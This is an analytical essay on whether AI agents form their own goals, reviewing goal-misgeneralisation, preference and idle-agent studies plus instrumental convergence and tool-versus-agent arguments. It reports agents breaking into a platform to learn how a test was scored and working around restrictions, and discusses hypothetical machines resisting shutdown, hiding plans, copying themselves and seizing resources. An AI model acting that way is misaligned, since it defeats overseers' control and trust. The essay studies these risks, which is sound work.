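Agents routinely choose subgoals, and long tasks require many of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the user's degree of involvement as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so an agent that works unsupervised for hours may still be serving a single request. Working out an unstated goal, as ARC-AGI-3 requires, is also different from an agent choosing its own.

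If a subgoal only serves an instruction, the agent should drop it once it stops being useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, which had to cross a grid one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time.

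The model was probably distracted by the keys rather than pursuing a new goal of collecting them. Keys in games and stories nearly always open something, so a model trained on such text could easily acquire a habit of heading for them. If collecting keys had been the model's goal, it would have picked up the useless key in far more than 17 per cent of the cases that required a detour. The result also comes from one small model in one kind of game.

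Google DeepMind researchers and collaborators had earlier asked how fully models pursue the goals that people do give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability, since a model can fail at a task because it is incapable or because it does not use the abilities it has. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

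where R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly.

In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so it could get a more accurate estimate by averaging several measurements. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when given only that task, then used those errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had used that skill fully. For example, if the towers averaged 15 centimetres with random choices, 17 with full use of the model's skill, and 16.2 in practice, the model's goal-directedness would be 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.6.

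Everitt's team tested eight models in March and April 2025. None clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not make full use of its abilities.

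The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tests, which may be untrue, and it covers only one simulated world of blocks. The researchers also left out reasoning models, because these often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that a model may skimp on measuring because developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, its low score would reflect a second aim competing with the one in the prompt.

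### Aims left over from training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of an unintended goal. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned its reward by getting the coin, but during training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the far right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end of the level.

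The network still cleared the obstacles skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, which is why researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels made the mistake less common.

Nobody gave the network the goal of running to the right, and its builders wanted something else, so Robin Hill's claim that the only will in a game-playing program is its builders' does not describe this case well. But the network lacked volitional autonomy, because it could not examine its goal or exchange it for a better one. A system can evidently have an unintended goal without that kind of autonomy.

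Two reports from 2026 describe much more capable agents going beyond their instructions. In August the independent evaluator METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's platform during a cybersecurity test, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

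The simplest explanation is that these agents were too zealous about passing a test or finishing a job they had been given, and going past a limit looked like a way to do it. Another explanation, closer to CoinRun, is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards whatever satisfies the checker. This could leave a model with a general tendency to find out how its work will be scored, even when its user would rather it did not. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents unscored work and seeing whether they still look for scoring rules. Neither explanation requires an agent to have formed a new purpose and chosen to follow it. Although the incidents are strong evidence that agents choose methods their users would forbid, they are weak evidence that agents choose their own goals.

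### Preferences that hold across situations

A stable preference could affect behaviour in many tasks without being the goal of any of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed a model two at a time and made it choose one, repeating the question with the order reversed. To turn the choices into a ranking, they gave each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, and fitted

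P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap in value into a probability. If x has a value of 1, y has a value of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

A single ranking fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

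Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably never intended. Different large models had similar rankings, so Mazeika's team suspects that the rankings come from overlap in the models' pretraining text.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. The team concludes that models increasingly use these values to guide decisions, but in this test the models only stated their preferences and did not have to act on them.

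Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the result about human lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" every time. In separate tests on five models, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted survey answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

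The neutral answers do not fully rule out the ranking. A truly indifferent model should have shown no consistent preference when forced to choose, and developers train models to say that all lives are equal, so "no preference" may be a learned reply. But Khan's experiment does show that the ranking depends on how the question is asked. A preference that disappears whenever the model can answer neutrally is unlikely to be a goal that drives its behaviour elsewhere.

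In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that language models made inconsistent choices even when the wording and order stayed fixed. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four sets, covering jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the dilemmas, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The models' choices were more inconsistent than independent random noise around one ranking could produce.

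Chawla's team proposes that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. A model that uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. This looks like a cycle, although no single ranking contains one. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did. It also took several rankings to fit some models' answers about city populations, where there is a right answer, so a mixture might come from competing guesses rather than competing values.

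Mazeika's team found the greatest coherence in the largest models, and all seven of Chawla's models were fairly small, so the two sets of results are compatible. One of Chawla's models, Gemma 4 31B, needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also separates two meanings of "coherent". A model may be consistent about the economic content of a choice, such as how much risk it will accept, and still be swayed by irrelevant features of its presentation.

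Even a perfectly consistent ranking need not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They obtained rankings from seven models that predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. Then they asked the models for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, telling them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had sometimes ranked high and sometimes low. Other language models judged pairs of results without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

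| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference, since 50 per cent is chance. The models could do better work, because they did so when simply asked to try harder. They also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the values that affected the work were ones that people had deliberately given them.

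A conscientious human translator might also do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, so this test could miss real preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's answers to questions mispredicted its choices in economic games, most consistently on its own payoff. So far, models' stated preferences look more like patterns in how they answer certain questions than like goals they work towards.

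### Agents left without a task

The most direct way to look for self-chosen goals is to run an agent without giving it a task. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running six leading models of the time three times each. Every model had a memory and could send messages to a human operator. Szeider told each model in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's closing note in one cycle became part of its input for the next.

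In seven runs, including all those by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the model set up a project. In one o3 run, the model outlined how ant colonies behave, then proposed improving ant-based search algorithms by adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four faults by going through the code step by step. In another four runs, models experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven runs, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, the model philosophized about its own nature.

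This looks a good deal like adopting a goal, but the prompt accounts for much of it. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that "must proactively choose what to explore". Exploring was therefore the assigned task, and the model chose only the subject. The model also could not stop, because the program kept calling it again, and seeing its own notes would help any subject persist. Nobody tested whether a model would continue its project when given a good reason to drop it. Szeider attributes the patterns to training and does not claim that the models are self-aware. No agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

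Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, used much barer prompts, such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." They gave ten models access to folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. The folders contained problems, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data. Each agent had up to 50 turns to read and write files and run code, and could end the session at any time.

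The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these open-ended runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. Most agents read until time ran out, often going over files they had already read. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0 per cent of runs produced something. Without that request, the rate ranged from zero for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 90 per cent for Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, but in more than half of its runs Apertus wrote only boilerplate. The overall rate was similar when the workspace was empty, at 16.0 per cent, so access to real problems did not noticeably prompt the agents to work on them.

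Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both experiments. It spent all three of Szeider's runs inquiring into its own nature, but produced a document or a self-chosen task in about a third of Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs. The two measures differ, since Szeider counted written reflection and Kozachek and Srivastava did not. Even so, the contrast suggests that how busy an agent seems when it has no task depends heavily on the prompt and on whether it is free to stop.

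None of the ten models was close to the frontier by November 2026. Nothing in the folders changed unless the agent changed it, so agents that respond to events would look less active than they are. The agents also could not ask questions. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, and if the run went no further, the researchers had to record it as inaction. But when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to look at the files and see what needed doing, it worked on one of the planted problems in 87 per cent of runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote something that contradicted the records.

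These findings broadly agree with *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), a survey that concludes that agents still depend on outside instructions and cannot maintain their own goals over long periods. This supports the volition premise as a description of current systems, but less strongly as a claim about what deep learning can produce. Instruction tuning trains assistants to wait for requests, so they may be passive only because nobody has rewarded them for anything else.

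### Agents that set their own practice goals

Some researchers build autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), which invent goals to practise on, much as a child might try to stack cups and then knock them over. The agent picks a goal, which its network receives as input along with the current situation. It then attempts the goal, checks whether it succeeded, learns from the result and picks another.

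The method depends on how the agent picks its goals. If it always chose easy or impossible ones, it would learn nothing. A common solution is to favour goals on which its success rate is changing fastest. Suppose a robot arm's success rate has gone from 98 to 99 per cent at touching a block and from 20 to 50 per cent at pushing it, but has stayed at zero for stacking two blocks. Under this rule, the arm mostly practises pushing and occasionally tries the other two. Once its success at pushing levels off and a few stacks begin to succeed, it switches to stacking.

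No one tells such an agent to stack blocks, so in one sense the goal is its own. But engineers chose the rule that favours fast progress, and usually also the range of possible goals and the test of success. A language model can widen the range by proposing goals in words, though someone still has to tell it what sort of goal to propose. Kozachek and Srivastava note that language-model agents in open-ended game worlds have always received either a goal or a built-in reward of this kind.

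By Dennett's argument, an agent's goals can be its own even if engineers gave it the rule for choosing them. A clearer difference between people and the robot arm is that people can decide not to follow such a rule. A teenager who is getting steadily better at a video game can decide that improving isn't worth her time. The robot arm can switch from pushing to stacking, but its rule gives it no way to stop pursuing progress.

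## Does a superintelligent system need goals of its own?

Current systems show little sign of volitional autonomy, but this matters to the singularity debate only if a superintelligent agent would need it. Some proponents write as though it would. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion linked the loss of human control to mental states such as consciousness, self-awareness or autonomy. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such writers tend to assume these states will arise without showing how. Critics who attack the idea of a machine acquiring a will are therefore responding to a view that some people hold. But the best-known argument for expecting dangerous behaviour from AI does not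 require a will.

### Means that serve almost any end

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a powerful enough robot would try to stop people switching it off. It would try to break into other machines to get more computing power, which would help it play. It would also try to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would help in every later game, and to protect its goal, since it would win fewer games if it no longer cared about chess.

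*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the idea more carefully and calls it the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

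An agent may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if its goal places no value on survival. Suppose the goal ranks ten possible outcomes. Accepting shutdown leads to one of them, and staying on lets the agent choose any of the other nine. If every ranking is equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent's favourite outcome is among those nine, which gives it a reason to stay on. But engineers do not pick goals at random, and they could try to train an agent to rank obeying a shutdown order above everything else. The calculation gives a reason to expect resistance where nobody has done this successfully.

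Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might change its final goal so that others would trust its promises. It might not bother to gather resources if it lacked the technology to do so easily, or if strong rivals already held them. He also expects less consistent agents than Omohundro does. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies such as circular preferences, since someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste a lifetime driving between them. Bostrom replies that such inconsistencies may do an agent very little harm if nobody exploits them. The circular choices that researchers have found in language models therefore don't rule out the other tendencies on his list.

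### The paperclip machine, step by step

Suppose a factory's owners tell an AI system to maximise the number of paperclips it ever makes. The story then needs five steps, which require different things of the system.

| Step | Does it assume generality? | Does it assume long-range planning? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system favours actions that lead to more paperclips | No | Only if it counts paperclips far in the future |
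| 2. It works out that more metal, power and money would mean more paperclips | Yes, it must understand the world outside the factory | Yes |
| 3. It realises that people may switch it off or change its goal | Yes, it must understand people and its own situation | Yes |
| 4. It hides its plans, copies itself or disables the switch | Yes | Yes |
| 5. It turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips | Yes, well beyond the human level | Yes |

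Step 4 follows from step 3 only if resistance looks worthwhile to the system. Suppose the system expects to make a million paperclips before its owners shut it down next year. If it resists and wins, it will make a trillion, and if it resists and loses, it will make none. Resisting gives a higher expected total whenever the chance of winning is above one in a million. But if the goal is modest, such as making a thousand paperclips by Friday, and cooperating has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, resisting is worthwhile only if it has an even higher chance of success.

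Even a modest goal can cause problems, though. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had a drawback that mattered to it. The goal therefore has to limit the agent's effort as well as the number of paperclips.

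The system does not form or revise a final goal in any of the five steps. The owners supplied the goal at the start, and everything else is a means to it. Volitional autonomy might even help here, since a machine that could question its purpose might decide that no more paperclips were needed.

The steps that assume generality are easier to attack. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its programmers define. More computing power would let the program search positions more deeply, but it could not steal electricity to get that power, because it can only make chess moves. Giving it a wider range of actions would, according to the post, beg the question. If people teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill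 combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This is right about chess engines, and it shows that Omohundro's robot is much more than a chess program with a faster processor. But in replying to the wider case, the post concedes the main point, that a system with a broad enough range of actions could behave as Omohundro describes. In 2018 that was mostly hypothetical. Engineers have since built agents that write and run programs, search the web and send messages, and some have bypassed the restrictions on a test to find out how it was scored. It is still uncertain how far ahead such agents plan and how consistently they pursue one outcome.

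### Would a superintelligence keep a foolish goal?

The paperclip story also assumes that a brilliant machine could go on caring only about paperclips. Bostrom defends this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom accepts a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or one that strongly wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long. Because the thesis is about which minds are possible, it does not predict which goals engineers are likely to produce.

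Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this thesis cannot do the work that people want from it. They set out the standard argument for existential risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

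Both philosophers accept premises 1 and 2, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. People can ask whether a task is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, or may leave the game to deal with something more important. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given goal without questioning the goal. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

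Müller and Cannon think the argument still fails if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people do revise their goals after thinking about them. If it means instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful, because AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but poses no threat. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version, AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the standard argument suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

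If they are right, part of the volition premise still holds, because a system that could not revise its own goals would not be a superintelligence, however good it was at its tasks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but argues that it can judge another goal only by its current one. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch, because changing its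 goal leads to more paperclips.

Discussing AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes considering a statement from concluding that it is true. The system could consider the statement that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false when the number of wins stays the same, and a more intelligent system is less likely to believe something false. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the system could see that the statement is true and still have no reason to care.

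His reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if discovering them compelled it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but doesn't claim to refute it. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes the stable final goals that the Tall Order would rule out. Even if the Tall Order were true, it wouldn't necessarily protect humans. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

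Häggström's argument about equivocation is the stronger one. Bostrom defines superintelligence in terms of performance, and someone can reason very well about a moral code without living by it. A historian, for example, may be able to explain exactly why a medieval monk fasted without feeling any reason to fast. Both premises can therefore be about broad competence, including at ethical reasoning.

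Häggström is less convincing about whether real systems would have stable goals. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not rise above paperclips, he answered that if it did, maximising paperclips had never been its final goal. This answer makes final goals stable by definition, so it cannot show that any particular system has one. Deep learning produces billions of weights and no explicit statement of a goal, and language models' preferences often change with the wording of a question. A system with several conflicting aims might well revise them on reflection, as people do. But Müller and Cannon give no good reason to think that the revisions would favour humanity, and even say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome. The ability to reflect would make such a system harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

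### Superintelligence as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler questions an assumption shared by both sides of this dispute, that superintelligence would be a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which superhuman ability arrives as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. Together they cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. Some of the products would be agents, but no agent would have to be in charge.

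Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job begins with a text in one language and ends with a text in another. Training for quality and efficiency would concentrate the system's computation on that job, and acquiring a power station would not improve the translation. Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to limit instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that it finishes in a few seconds. The pressure to gather resources and avoid shutdown comes mainly from goals with no clear limit in scope or time.

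It is debatable whether a collection of services would count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which refers to a single intellect, but its effects on science and industry could be just as large. Drexler warns that the same services could strengthen people with bad intentions and help them build dangerous agents. He also says researchers need to study when agent-like behaviour might emerge from many services working together.

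### Tools that turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed a similar distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool only displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

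The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, disagrees for two reasons, one of them economic. People would rather be driven to their destination than given directions. Keeping a person in the loop also limits speed. If the person accounts for a fraction h of the time each decision takes, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. If h is one half, the process can become at most twice as fast. People can also become a source of errors. In chess tournaments that let humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, players increasingly lost because of their own interventions, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square, and their role was reduced mainly to preparing openings.

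Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, what data to collect and how long to compute will learn more from the same resources. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman only when it went beyond human games and explored new positions by playing against itself. Since an agent can always decline to act, the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

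This second argument supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Gwern counts choices inside a computation as actions, such as which words in a sentence a network gives most weight to. A translation system can make such choices and still be one of Drexler's bounded services. Today's agents also learned most of what they know by predicting existing text, which is how a tool would learn. The economic argument is stronger because it concerns acting in the world. Drexler can accept much of it, since his services include agents for particular tasks. He denies only that anyone would gain much from an agent that has open-ended goals and keeps rebuilding itself.

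People who start with a pure tool might still turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow. The owner's most powerful resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan could be to let it act. Someone would still have to approve the plan, but owners who rely on the tool's advice might do so without much thought.

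### Bengio's Scientist AI

Concerned about the danger from agents, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world from evidence without acting on it, and people could use it to speed up research or to check what other AI systems propose to do. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), it consists of a model of the world and an "inference machine" that uses the model to answer questions. It gives several possible answers, each with a probability.

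Considering several theories at once could make Scientist AI a cautious guard. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power grid. Scientist AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to a theory on which the change has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and 0.1 to a rival theory on which the chance is 20 per cent. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent. If the operators have set a limit of 1 per cent, the guard blocks the change, even though the risk is below the limit on the likelier theory.

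The proposal shows that a system could, at least in principle, have great predictive ability without being an agent. It is less clear that the system would stay that way. A system that predicts the effects of any action is one step from being an agent in Karnofsky's sense, since a short program could pick the action with the best predicted effects and carry it out. Another limitation is that a guard protects only the people who install it.

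### What companies have chosen to build

Gwern's economic prediction has done well so far. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on building agents that could plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. Programmers now use agents that edit files, run tests and correct their own mistakes, whereas earlier tools only suggested the next line of code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the obvious explanation that users want agents and selling them makes business sense.

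These products are still very different from the paperclip machine. Most of their tasks have an end, and the user sets the goal. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, as in Drexler's picture, where developing a system is separate from using it. But one network now does the translating, the coding and the mathematics, whereas Drexler expected broad ability to come mainly from combining specialised parts. Tasks may also become more open-ended. "Book me a flight" is finished when the ticket arrives, but an agent told to "look after my finances" could work for decades, which gives it more reason to plan ahead and avoid interruption.

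### Which scenarios need a will?

| Scenario | Must the machine form its own ends? | Must it be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects the purpose people gave it and adopts one it considers better | Yes | Yes |
| It seizes resources or resists shutdown to achieve a goal that people gave it | No | Yes, with broad knowledge and long-range plans |
| AI services carry science and technology far beyond human ability | No | No, though some services may be agents |
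| A government or company uses superhuman services to take power | No | No, because people can supply the goal and direct each step |

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion does not require the machine to form its own goals. His ultraintelligent machine has to be good at designing machines, and he hoped it would be docile. The premise that task-driven systems don't form their own goals therefore counts against stories in which a machine rebels on its own initiative, and equally against hopeful stories in which it grows wise enough to correct its makers' values.

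The goal in the paperclip scenario also need not be the one that people intended. The CoinRun network ran to the right because of an accident of training, and a far more capable system could pursue an accidental goal just as single-mindedly without having chosen it. This kind of danger depends on whether deep learning can produce agents with enough general knowledge and foresight, and whether people can control the goals that training gives them.

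## Can further training of the present kind close the remaining gaps?

Today's agents know far more about the world than the systems of 2017 did, but they still fall short of people at some kinds of work. Many proponents expect further training to close these gaps. The extrapolation premise is that it will not, no matter how much these systems improve at the tasks people give them.

### The monkey and the moon

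The "first-step fallacy" is the assumption that AI researchers have been moving along a continuum towards real intelligence ever since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the name, and Hubert Dreyfus took it up. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the assumption to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the same assumption in claims about the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3.

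Dreyfus argues that success at one task is not automatically evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because it may depend on something that is useless for later steps. But it doesn't follow that deep learning can't lead to general intelligence. The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone knows where the moon is and roughly what it takes to get there. Nobody knows that about general intelligence, so a critic has to argue that deep learning can't reach it.

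Some observations would help show whether further training of the present kind can close the remaining gaps. If it can, what a system learns from earlier tasks should make later, different tasks easier. Deep Blue's skill was no help outside chess, but pretraining gives one model a head start in translation, programming and mathematics. The errors that critics point to should also become rarer as systems improve, including on tests built after the critics wrote. If further training cannot close the gaps, gains would cluster around the training data and level off elsewhere.

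Even if progress levelled off, that would not settle the question, as Mitchell's history of the field shows. In the 1980s, neural networks solved fairly simple problems but did not scale up to complex ones, and an observer in 1990 could reasonably have called them the wrong approach. Two decades later, huge data sets, parallel chips and better training methods made them the leading technique. Expert systems, which applied rules written by people, also disappointed in the 1980s. They failed in new situations because the rules left out the common sense that human experts rely on, and they never recovered in the way neural networks did.

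Mitchell, like Dreyfus, considered common sense the main obstacle. In 2021 she wrote that deep networks often learned shortcuts, statistical associations that produce right answers for the wrong reasons, and so failed to transfer what they had learned. She left open whether more layers and more data would fix this or whether something fundamental was missing. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly completed a set of games designed to be unlike the public examples. This is the kind of result we would expect if the gap is one of degree, though one family of games cannot settle the question.

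### What a hundred times the compute buys

In the early 2020s the case for a continuum rested largely on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, write it as

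L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average loss in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much loss the limited network and the limited data add, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those additions shrink as N and D grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

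DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and its limited data add 0.163, bringing the loss to about 1.94. With ten times the weights and ten times the data, these additions fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. This halves the part of the loss above E, but it takes about a hundred times as much computation, because compute grows roughly with N × D. Halving that part again would require another hundredfold increase in compute.

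Besiroglu's team reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the fit worse. With their constants, the formula gives the same two models losses of 1.97 and 1.89. Their estimate of E, the floor, is 1.82, so the original constants put the larger model's loss slightly below it. Both versions of the formula describe smooth improvement, but small fitting errors are enough to change the estimate of how much is left to gain.

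The loss also does not show which abilities a model has gained. It is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives those answers rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by only about 0.0002, and nobody watching the loss would notice that it had learned arithmetic. Many tiny gains in predicting ordinary prose could lower the loss much more without adding any skill users care about.

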